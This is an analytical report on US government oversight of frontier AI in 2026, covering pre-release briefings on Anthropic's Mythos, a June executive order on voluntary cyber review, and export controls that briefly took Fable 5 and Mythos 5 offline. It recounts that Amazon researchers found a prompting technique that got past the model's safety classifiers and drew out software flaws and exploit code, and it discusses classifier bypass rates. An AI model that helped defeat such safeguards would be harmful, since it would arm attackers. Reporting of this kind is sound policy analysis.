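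About a week before the Mythos launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two cybersecurity firms, and asked how secure AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to The Star's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the meeting.

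The bank meeting is the best evidence that early notice did some good. Bessent could hardly have called the meeting for that day if he had first learned of the model from the announcement. It is not known what the banks did with the warning.

### Whether the limited release was Anthropic's choice

Everything on record indicates that Anthropic itself decided to restrict the model. In the system card, the company wrote that "we decided" to do so because of what its own tests had shown about hacking. In a footnote, it added that the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. No law required the restriction either, and no official has claimed credit for it.

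The government's behavior afterward fits this account. Agencies were trying to get access to Mythos, and in mid-April the White House was negotiating the terms, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" and of exploiting the model "to find friendly ears in the government". If the administration had asked for the restriction, it would have had little reason to complain about the warnings that justified it. Someone in a briefing may still have urged caution after Anthropic had already decided on it, in which case the consultation would have reinforced the choice without causing it.

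The official had a fair point about motive. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation arose from a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge blocked the designation in March, but the litigation continued, and Axios reported that Anthropic still could not get Pentagon contracts. Mythos gave the rest of the government a reason to talk to the company again. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was due to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17 to discuss the model. Briefing officials early was responsible, and it also helped Anthropic in a political fight. The company could have had both motives, and the public record can't show how much each one mattered.

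### The White House objects to a wider release

At the end of April the government did try to influence who could use Mythos. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations to the roughly 50 that already had access. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on April 29 that the White House opposed the plan (relayed by AFP in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026). An administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg.

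Officials were concerned about misuse and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. A small group of unauthorized users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, which made it harder to argue that the company could control access for more than twice as many organizations. Officials also feared that with 120 organizations using the model, Anthropic would not have enough computing power left to serve the government properly. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

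The concern about computing power has nothing to do with whether a wider release would be safe. The NSA was already using Mythos, so the government was both a reviewer of the risks and a customer that wanted good service. More users meant more competition for the same machines, but also more power companies and hospitals repairing their software. An official who weighs these interests in private can present a customer's complaint as a security judgment, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

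An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more organizations.

None of these reports mentions an order or any legal power behind the White House's objection, so on that evidence it was a request, though some headlines described the White House as blocking the expansion. Anthropic did have reason not to ignore it, because the company stood to gain from an executive action the White House was considering, which could let agencies use its models despite the Pentagon's designation. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to whichever agency negotiates the contract. Still, no official is on record linking the executive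 action to the Mythos expansion, so there is evidence of pressure but not of a clear threat.

Five weeks later, the company announced a much larger expansion than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, said the program would add about 150 organizations across more than 15 countries, including many that work in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the US government. President Trump signed his order on voluntary review the same day.

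The objection did not hold the program to its original size, so either Anthropic satisfied the officials or they gave way. The objection may have delayed the expansion by a few weeks and shaped the security requirements or the choice of organizations. These effects are impossible to confirm because Anthropic published neither its original list nor the date on which it had meant to add the 70.

### OpenAI's demonstration for federal cyber staff

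OpenAI wanted more people to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, its model for cybersecurity work, and on April 21, 2026, it demonstrated the model to about 50 people who defend federal networks. Most of them handled day-to-day security, and some came from national security agencies. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was starting briefings that week for the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The company was also talking to American state governments.

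OpenAI had already released the model the week before to customers who passed the vetting for its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which was the same for government and commercial applicants. The event counts as a pre-release consultation because it took place before general availability, but it came too late to affect the first release. The audience was also made up of people who patch networks, and they don't usually decide whether a model should go on sale.

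The event resembled a sales presentation, though a useful one. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, used it to argue for the company's approach to releasing such models, with a heavily safeguarded version for the public and a more permissive one for vetted defenders. He said this would let organizations such as local water utilities use advanced tools. His argument clearly implied a comparison with Mythos, which Anthropic had given to a hand-picked group. Axios did not report any request from officials to change the model or its release.

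### Agreements with five developers

By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five companies. NIST announced the ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5 and said it had renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identified these partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not explain what had changed in them. Meta and Amazon, which had both signed the White House commitments of 2023, do not appear in the announcement.

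By the time of the new agreements, CAISI had moved closer to the security agencies. In 2025 Lutnick had assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also provide for classified testing and let evaluators from across the government take part. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. This gives CAISI access to knowledge it lacks, as the nuclear project had done for Anthropic, but it also means the public can see less of the work.

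NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations shows that CAISI was busy and that companies kept coming back, but not how often officials saw a model early enough to influence its release. The announcement gives the figure after mentioning tests before release, tests after release and other research, so the total may include all of these. NIST did not say how many of the models were still unreleased, and it did not list the models or their developers. There is also no count of the evaluations that led a company to change something.

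### Whether the agencies could use what they learned

A briefing helps only if the officials who receive it can act on it, and CISA, the agency best placed to pass on warnings about Mythos, was weakened. It had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The administration's nominee for permanent director had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation.

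Two weeks after the launch, CISA still couldn't use Mythos Preview. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA was the reason. CISA got access in June, Defense One (2026) reported, and by July it was using the model to look for flaws in government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). The same article dates the NSA's use to April, about two months before CISA, whose main job is civilian defense, got the model.

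The administration had moved influence over cyber policy to the White House's ONCD. ONCD's head, Sean Cairncross, led the response to Mythos and took part in the negotiations over access for civilian agencies. People inside and outside the government doubted that his office could do this well. Jake Braun, a former White House deputy cyber director, said in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that it takes agencies such as CISA and NIST to turn meetings with industry into policy. He called engagement for its own sake "usually a huge waste of time" unless staff follow up on it and talk to the people who run the systems.

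Federal technology leaders complained privately that ONCD had not adequately briefed them on how to use Mythos or scan for vulnerabilities with it, according to Defense One. Their complaint suggests that the information Anthropic gave senior officials in the spring was slow to reach the people who had to secure the government's own networks. It does not prove that the office lacked technical knowledge, because the complaint was about guidance.

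## The executive order of June 2026 and its voluntary review

The White House issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, to turn improvised consultations like those over Mythos into a regular procedure and to test models more thoroughly. A former federal official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* said that in earlier evaluations the companies had done "a lot of hand holding," explaining what they expected a model to do. The official said the government now felt ready to examine models on its own.

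### The canceled signing

ONCD, the White House cyber office, began working on the order with the largest AI companies at the end of April. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the wording and told officials what they could not accept, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays a Politico report. ONCD's lawyers asked industry representatives to sign nondisclosure agreements. The draft did not go through the usual round of comments from other departments, so these companies may have known it better than parts of the government did.

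Trump's advisers disagreed about how strictly to oversee new AI models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had floated vetting them "just like an FDA drug", which needs the agency's approval before it can be sold, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, reportedly played the idea down. By late May, officials described three camps to Politico. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, wanted the lightest rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Emil Michael, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared China would get hold of them. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily.

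Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 in front of technology executives. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in flight. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken with Trump since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down in the race with China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The industry was split, and Semafor reported that OpenAI had supported the order.

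The review was already voluntary in the draft that Trump rejected. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text, which includes the licensing clause that some later accounts, including Just Security's, describe as an addition to the June version. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists only two notable differences between the versions: NIST's part in the consultations now runs through the commerce secretary, and the government's access to a model shrank from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some in the industry had asked for 14 days.

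Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several large AI companies helped by telling officials that models were getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off a framework forever. Sacks joined a meeting on June 1 by phone. Trump approved the 30-day version that night, once he felt enough of the industry accepted it, and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

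The episode shows how much influence the companies had over the terms of their own review. A few phone calls stopped the order, and the revised version cut the government's maximum testing time by two thirds.

### What the order provides

The review covers only a model's hacking ability. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests that measure a model's cyber capabilities. They had to consult ONCD, NIST and the president's science adviser. A model above a certain threshold becomes a covered frontier model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

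The NSA's director makes the final decision. On a strict reading of the text in the Federal Register, the director decides only the threshold, but lawyers generally take the text to include the designation of individual models. Either way, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

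NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that Sacks wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not routine updates. The order contains no such limit, so a developer that relied on his description would have no recourse if the NSA's director took a broader view of which models are covered.

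In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) accepts that the tests should stay secret but objects to a secret standard. She proposes that CAISI publish the general standard and that the NSA add the classified details in an annex. But she cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, published a week after the signing, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order.

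The order is also vague about how company secrets will be protected. It makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but does not define "appropriate" or set a penalty for a leak. It does not specify whether officials get a model's weights or only use the model through the developer's systems. This matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

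Section 2(d) creates a separate body, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, for flaws in ordinary software. The Treasury had 30 days to form it with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, verify reported flaws, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing the patches. The order does not require companies that join to submit their models for review.

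The choice of the Treasury surprised people in the industry, because CISA and NIST usually lead such work. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the choice to concern for the financial sector and to Bessent's activity since Mythos. In July, the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Companies that join also take a legal risk. Ropes & Gray notes that litigants could subpoena the data these companies share, and that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects only exchanges that meet its conditions.

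Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, but the clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as the legal basis for a license. They can still use any powers that other laws give them, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. The clause does not bind Congress, and a president can revise or repeal it with another order, as the law firm Linklaters notes.

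### What the 30 days precede

The order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", a phrase that implies the government is itself a trusted partner. This window comes before the first release to outside organizations such as banks or software companies, which may be long before the public release. Many journalists reported instead that the government would see models up to 30 days before their public release, as in WIRED, O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

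The order's wording gives officials more notice of a staged release than the press accounts suggest. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company announced it in April. Under the order, a 30-day review would have ended before those partners got the model, and officials would have had those additional weeks to prepare.

The order does not specify how to count the days if a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model directly to the public. The public release would then presumably end the window. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials access for three days would still meet the terms. The developer also sets the planned release date from which the days are counted back.

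### One model's path through the review

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model to 20 partner companies on October 1 and to the public on November 15. The order sets out the following steps, although the unpublished framework that officials completed in August may add to them.

1. **Asking about the model.** During development, the company decides whether to ask the government if the model is covered. It may decline. Tillipman notes that the NSA's director can designate a model without a request, but before release the agency would normally need the company's cooperation to test it. Officials who dislike a refusal can only ask again.
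2. **Designation.** If the company cooperates, officials run the classified tests and the NSA's director decides. The company cannot veto the result, and the order gives it no appeal. But designation alone creates no duty to do anything.
3. **Access.** The company decides whether to let officials examine the covered model further, and the two sides negotiate the terms. A full 30-day window would open on September 1. The company may offer less time or none.
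4. **Findings.** Suppose that on September 20 testers find that the model can break into hospital networks. They can ask for stronger safeguards or a delay. The company decides whether to agree, and the order contains no procedure for settling a disagreement or extending the window.
5. **Trusted partners.** The company and the government "collaborate" to choose who gets early access. The order does not provide for a tie-breaker. If officials object to one of the 20 companies, the developer can include it anyway.
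6. **Public release.** The company decides. The order requires no approval on November 15, even if officials still consider the model dangerous.

The law firm WilmerHale reads the text the same way. Its *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) advised clients that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers control the timing. Step 4 is the weak point, because thirty days may be too short to agree on how serious a flaw is and then repair it. The Brennan Center asks what happens if the time runs out while the two sides still disagree. Under the order alone, the developer can go ahead with the release, and officials who want to stop it need another legal power to do so.

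### Whether developers can really refuse

Tillipman argues that the government doesn't need a licensing law because it is such an important customer. An agency that buys AI could give a higher rating to a bidder whose model has gone through the review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. Agencies would find this convenient, since few can judge a model's hacking ability themselves. The federal FedRAMP program developed in a similar way. It began as guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and Congress eventually wrote it into law.

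Such conditions can also reach developers that sell nothing directly to the government, because a federal contractor may have to demand the same commitments from its suppliers. Tillipman points to a presidential memorandum, issued within days of the order, that requires defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct at odds with its AI policies. The memorandum also covers subcontractors.

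Developers had also seen how a dispute with the government could hurt a company. Besides the supply-chain designation, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had led to a government-wide ban on its products, which a court temporarily blocked. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting with. The power to help choose trusted partners adds to this concern, because companies benefit from early access to a strong model.

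Much of this is a forecast. Tillipman does not cite a contract that requires a developer to join the review, and the Anthropic dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models, not testing. Still, her account of the incentives is convincing for the leading developers, who matter most here, because they already sell to the government and want to sell more. OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access to its covered models.

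The order's other critics think it is too weak. Just Security argues that a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind about cooperating. CSIS doubts that the order will change much, because five major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. Both criticisms are compatible with Tillipman's, because procurement puts the most pressure on companies that were already cooperating and very little on a developer that neither sells to the government nor supplies anyone who does.

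The administration replied that the review was voluntary and narrow. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", the White House science office wrote, adding that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. This answers the fear of a general licensing system, but not the argument about procurement, which doesn't depend on licensing. Tech Policy Press reported that even after the drafters added the clause on licensing, Sacks, an ally of the administration, told a senior official that voluntary reviews might become mandatory.

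One White House official told Politico of the May version, "It wasn't compulsory, but we got a commitment from all of them". The companies had apparently agreed to take part before Trump signed the order. The government had not committed in return to leave reviewed models alone, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic.

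## The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary review. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

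### Testing and notice before the launch

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of its researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards, while the US government, UK AISI and private firms tested them. The safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, which Anthropic set to block many probably harmless requests so that a trick that fooled them slightly would still not unlock anything dangerous. Anthropic called this extra blocking a "safety margin" and made it much larger than in any earlier launch.

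A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the launch date several times and that the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic soon went further and said the government had explicitly approved the release, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported. Only Anthropic and people close to it have described such an approval. Even a written approval would not have stopped BIS from using its own powers.

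Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June executive order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had told the company this release would be the first test case for the order. It is hard to see what honoring the order would have required, because the review was voluntary, the classified tests were not due until August 1, and a 30-day window could not fit into the seven days between the signing and the launch. The order also has no procedure for a flaw found after release.

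Trust was already low because of a dispute over who could use Mythos Preview. Administration officials had opposed adding 70 organizations to Project Glasswing in April, but later approved Anthropic's list of 111. The company then told them about roughly 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays this account from the *Washington Post*, along with a report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

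The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off the telecommunications company without any such threat. Some reports identified the telecommunications company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

After Fable 5 launched, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about this.

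On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite two sources familiar with Amazon. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a different account, in which Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

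On Friday morning Bessent, Cairncross, Wiles and others met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

The two sides disagree about the next few hours. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on these efforts early Friday. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Officials had not yet invoked a legal power, so the demand was still a request, but the deadline implied that they might invoke one.

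Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with about half a dozen officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and less risky than a general jailbreak. Trump's adviser David Sacks later alleged that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass (Albergotti 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused.

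Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, told Amodei to expect a letter imposing export controls. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei called back when he realized it would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The restriction applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. no customer anywhere could use either model. If the official's account is right, Lutnick used an export rule to remove the models from the American market as well.

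### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter is private and applies to one company, unlike most export rules, which are public and apply to every exporter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular buyers in China, and public restrictions often follow.

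The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review. Officials from several agencies had discussed Fable 5 at the White House that morning, but such meetings have no set criteria.

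Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export".

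The letter relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
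- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS inform a company that specific exports need a license. BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users, or serve military intelligence purposes, in countries of concern such as China and Russia.

### Why lawyers doubt that using a hosted model is an export

Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. A customer in Toronto who sends it a request receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the agency's website and that many companies rely on them.

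The law firm also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have that power, but it is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power an agency already has.

Even if remote access can be an export, the model must also be something whose export the department controls. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter does not identify that item. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 covered model weights, but the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it.

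The order was also unusually broad. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet the license requirement covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2), and on what basis it could have skipped that process. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

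Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government's finding of risk a factual basis. The firm also suggests a narrower reading of the order, as an attempt by BIS to control the models' offensive output rather than a claim of authority over AI models in general. That reading would fit the stated concern better, but it doesn't explain why the order covered every use of Fable 5, including writing essays.

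Anthropic complied with the order the same evening, and the government withdrew it 18 days later. One customer sued to overturn the order. A company facing criminal penalties has little reason to test a doubtful order by disobeying it, so in practice the order bound Anthropic whether or not it was lawful.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services could use the models. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround found by Amazon and five other companies gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, anyone with an account could have used abilities that the company had reserved for vetted partners.

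Anthropic tested that claim on other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company concluded that the technique had got past the classifiers only in the safety margin, where they block routine defensive work as a precaution.

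Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser, largely agreed. She reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, according to Fortune (2026), and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Neither Moussouris nor the group of signatories is fully disinterested, because Anthropic requested her review and many of the signatories use such models in their work.

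Anthropic's comparison shows that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special so far, but not what else it could reveal. Someone who gets a strong model to find easy flaws might use the same technique to find hard ones that weaker models would miss. Ruling that out would require testing the technique on much harder targets, and Anthropic's account does not describe such a test. Officials have not described one either, although a US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests.

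The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has long warned about extreme risks from AI, had some sympathy for the government. Its *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If users can easily get past those safeguards, the danger Anthropic described returns. This argument justifies an urgent investigation, but not necessarily a worldwide shutdown over a technique that, according to Anthropic's tests, had so far produced only what less capable models could also produce.

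An administration official told Axios that other models were not security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it added to an attacker's existing tools, while the official looked at the power of the model behind the safeguards. By the official's standard, almost any jailbreak of Fable 5 could justify an order.

### The negotiations and the new classifier

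Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. The talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate and the company made more. The heads of various agencies then approved the changes one by one.

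On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5. Organizations on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees no longer needed a license to use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because the government knew exactly who would use it.

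He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" suggests a licensing system, which Trump had declined to create in an order he signed four weeks earlier.

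The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic reported that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The figure covers only that technique. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and it also monitors accounts for patterns of misuse.

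The new classifier hinders ordinary programmers because it blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging than the old one did. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms but did not say how common they were, so outsiders can't weigh the added safety against the lost usefulness.

According to Anthropic, CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong." CAISI could have believed this and still rejected the first fixes, since safeguards can be strong overall and have a specific gap. But its judgment makes the shutdown harder to justify, because the government's own specialists apparently thought highly of safeguards that other officials had treated as an emergency.

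### What Anthropic promised afterward

Anthropic published four commitments on June 30.

| Anthropic's commitment | What it leaves open | Who could tell if Anthropic broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Give officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in security, and to their safeguards | Who decides which models qualify, and how many days officials get | The agencies involved |
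| Investigate significant jailbreaks, notify officials quickly, share new safeguards for testing and join the software-flaw clearinghouse | What counts as "significant" or quick | The agencies and other clearinghouse members |
| Set up teams and provide computing power for joint research | How many people and how much computing power | The agencies involved |
| Work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry | Any deadline, and whether competitors will agree | The public, if a standard appears |

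Lutnick also attached conditions to the withdrawal, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. These terms overlap with Anthropic's public commitments and are just as general.

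None of these promises comes with a stated penalty. BIS could issue another letter if Anthropic broke one, but section 744.22 requires a finding about military intelligence risk, and a broken promise to share computing power would not establish such a risk. Still, the company has strong reasons to keep the government satisfied, because Lutnick has shown how quickly he can shut down its best product. Customers and competitors have no evident way to enforce the commitments. The government did not promise to give Anthropic its evidence, or time to respond, before issuing another order.

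Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. An agreed scale would have helped on June 12, when Anthropic and the officials had no common measure of severity. But the scale would be voluntary, and BIS would not have to follow it.

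### The claim of political leverage

Some observers suspected that the administration was using the order to punish or pressure Anthropic. Just Security linked this speculation to the Pentagon's earlier designation of the company and to the lack of a public explanation for singling out its models. In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

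The way officials talked about the company adds to the suspicion. One told Axios that some in the administration had wanted to give Anthropic a chance and that "they screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Neither remark describes a technical standard a developer could meet.

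The earlier threat of controls suggests that Amazon's report was not the only cause. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* describes the report as the last straw after the quarrel over Project Glasswing. It also notes that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the *Washington Post*, whose account put more weight on that quarrel. Albergotti also reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this suspicion in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

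There is also good evidence that the order was not meant to punish Anthropic. Sacks and a White House official denied any link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Bessent, who took Jassy's warning, had earlier worked with Wiles to repair relations with Anthropic. Amazon had at least $13 billion invested in the company and little obvious reason to invent a problem. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before imposing the controls, and they lifted the controls after technical changes. None of the reports on the settlement mentions a concession by Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute.

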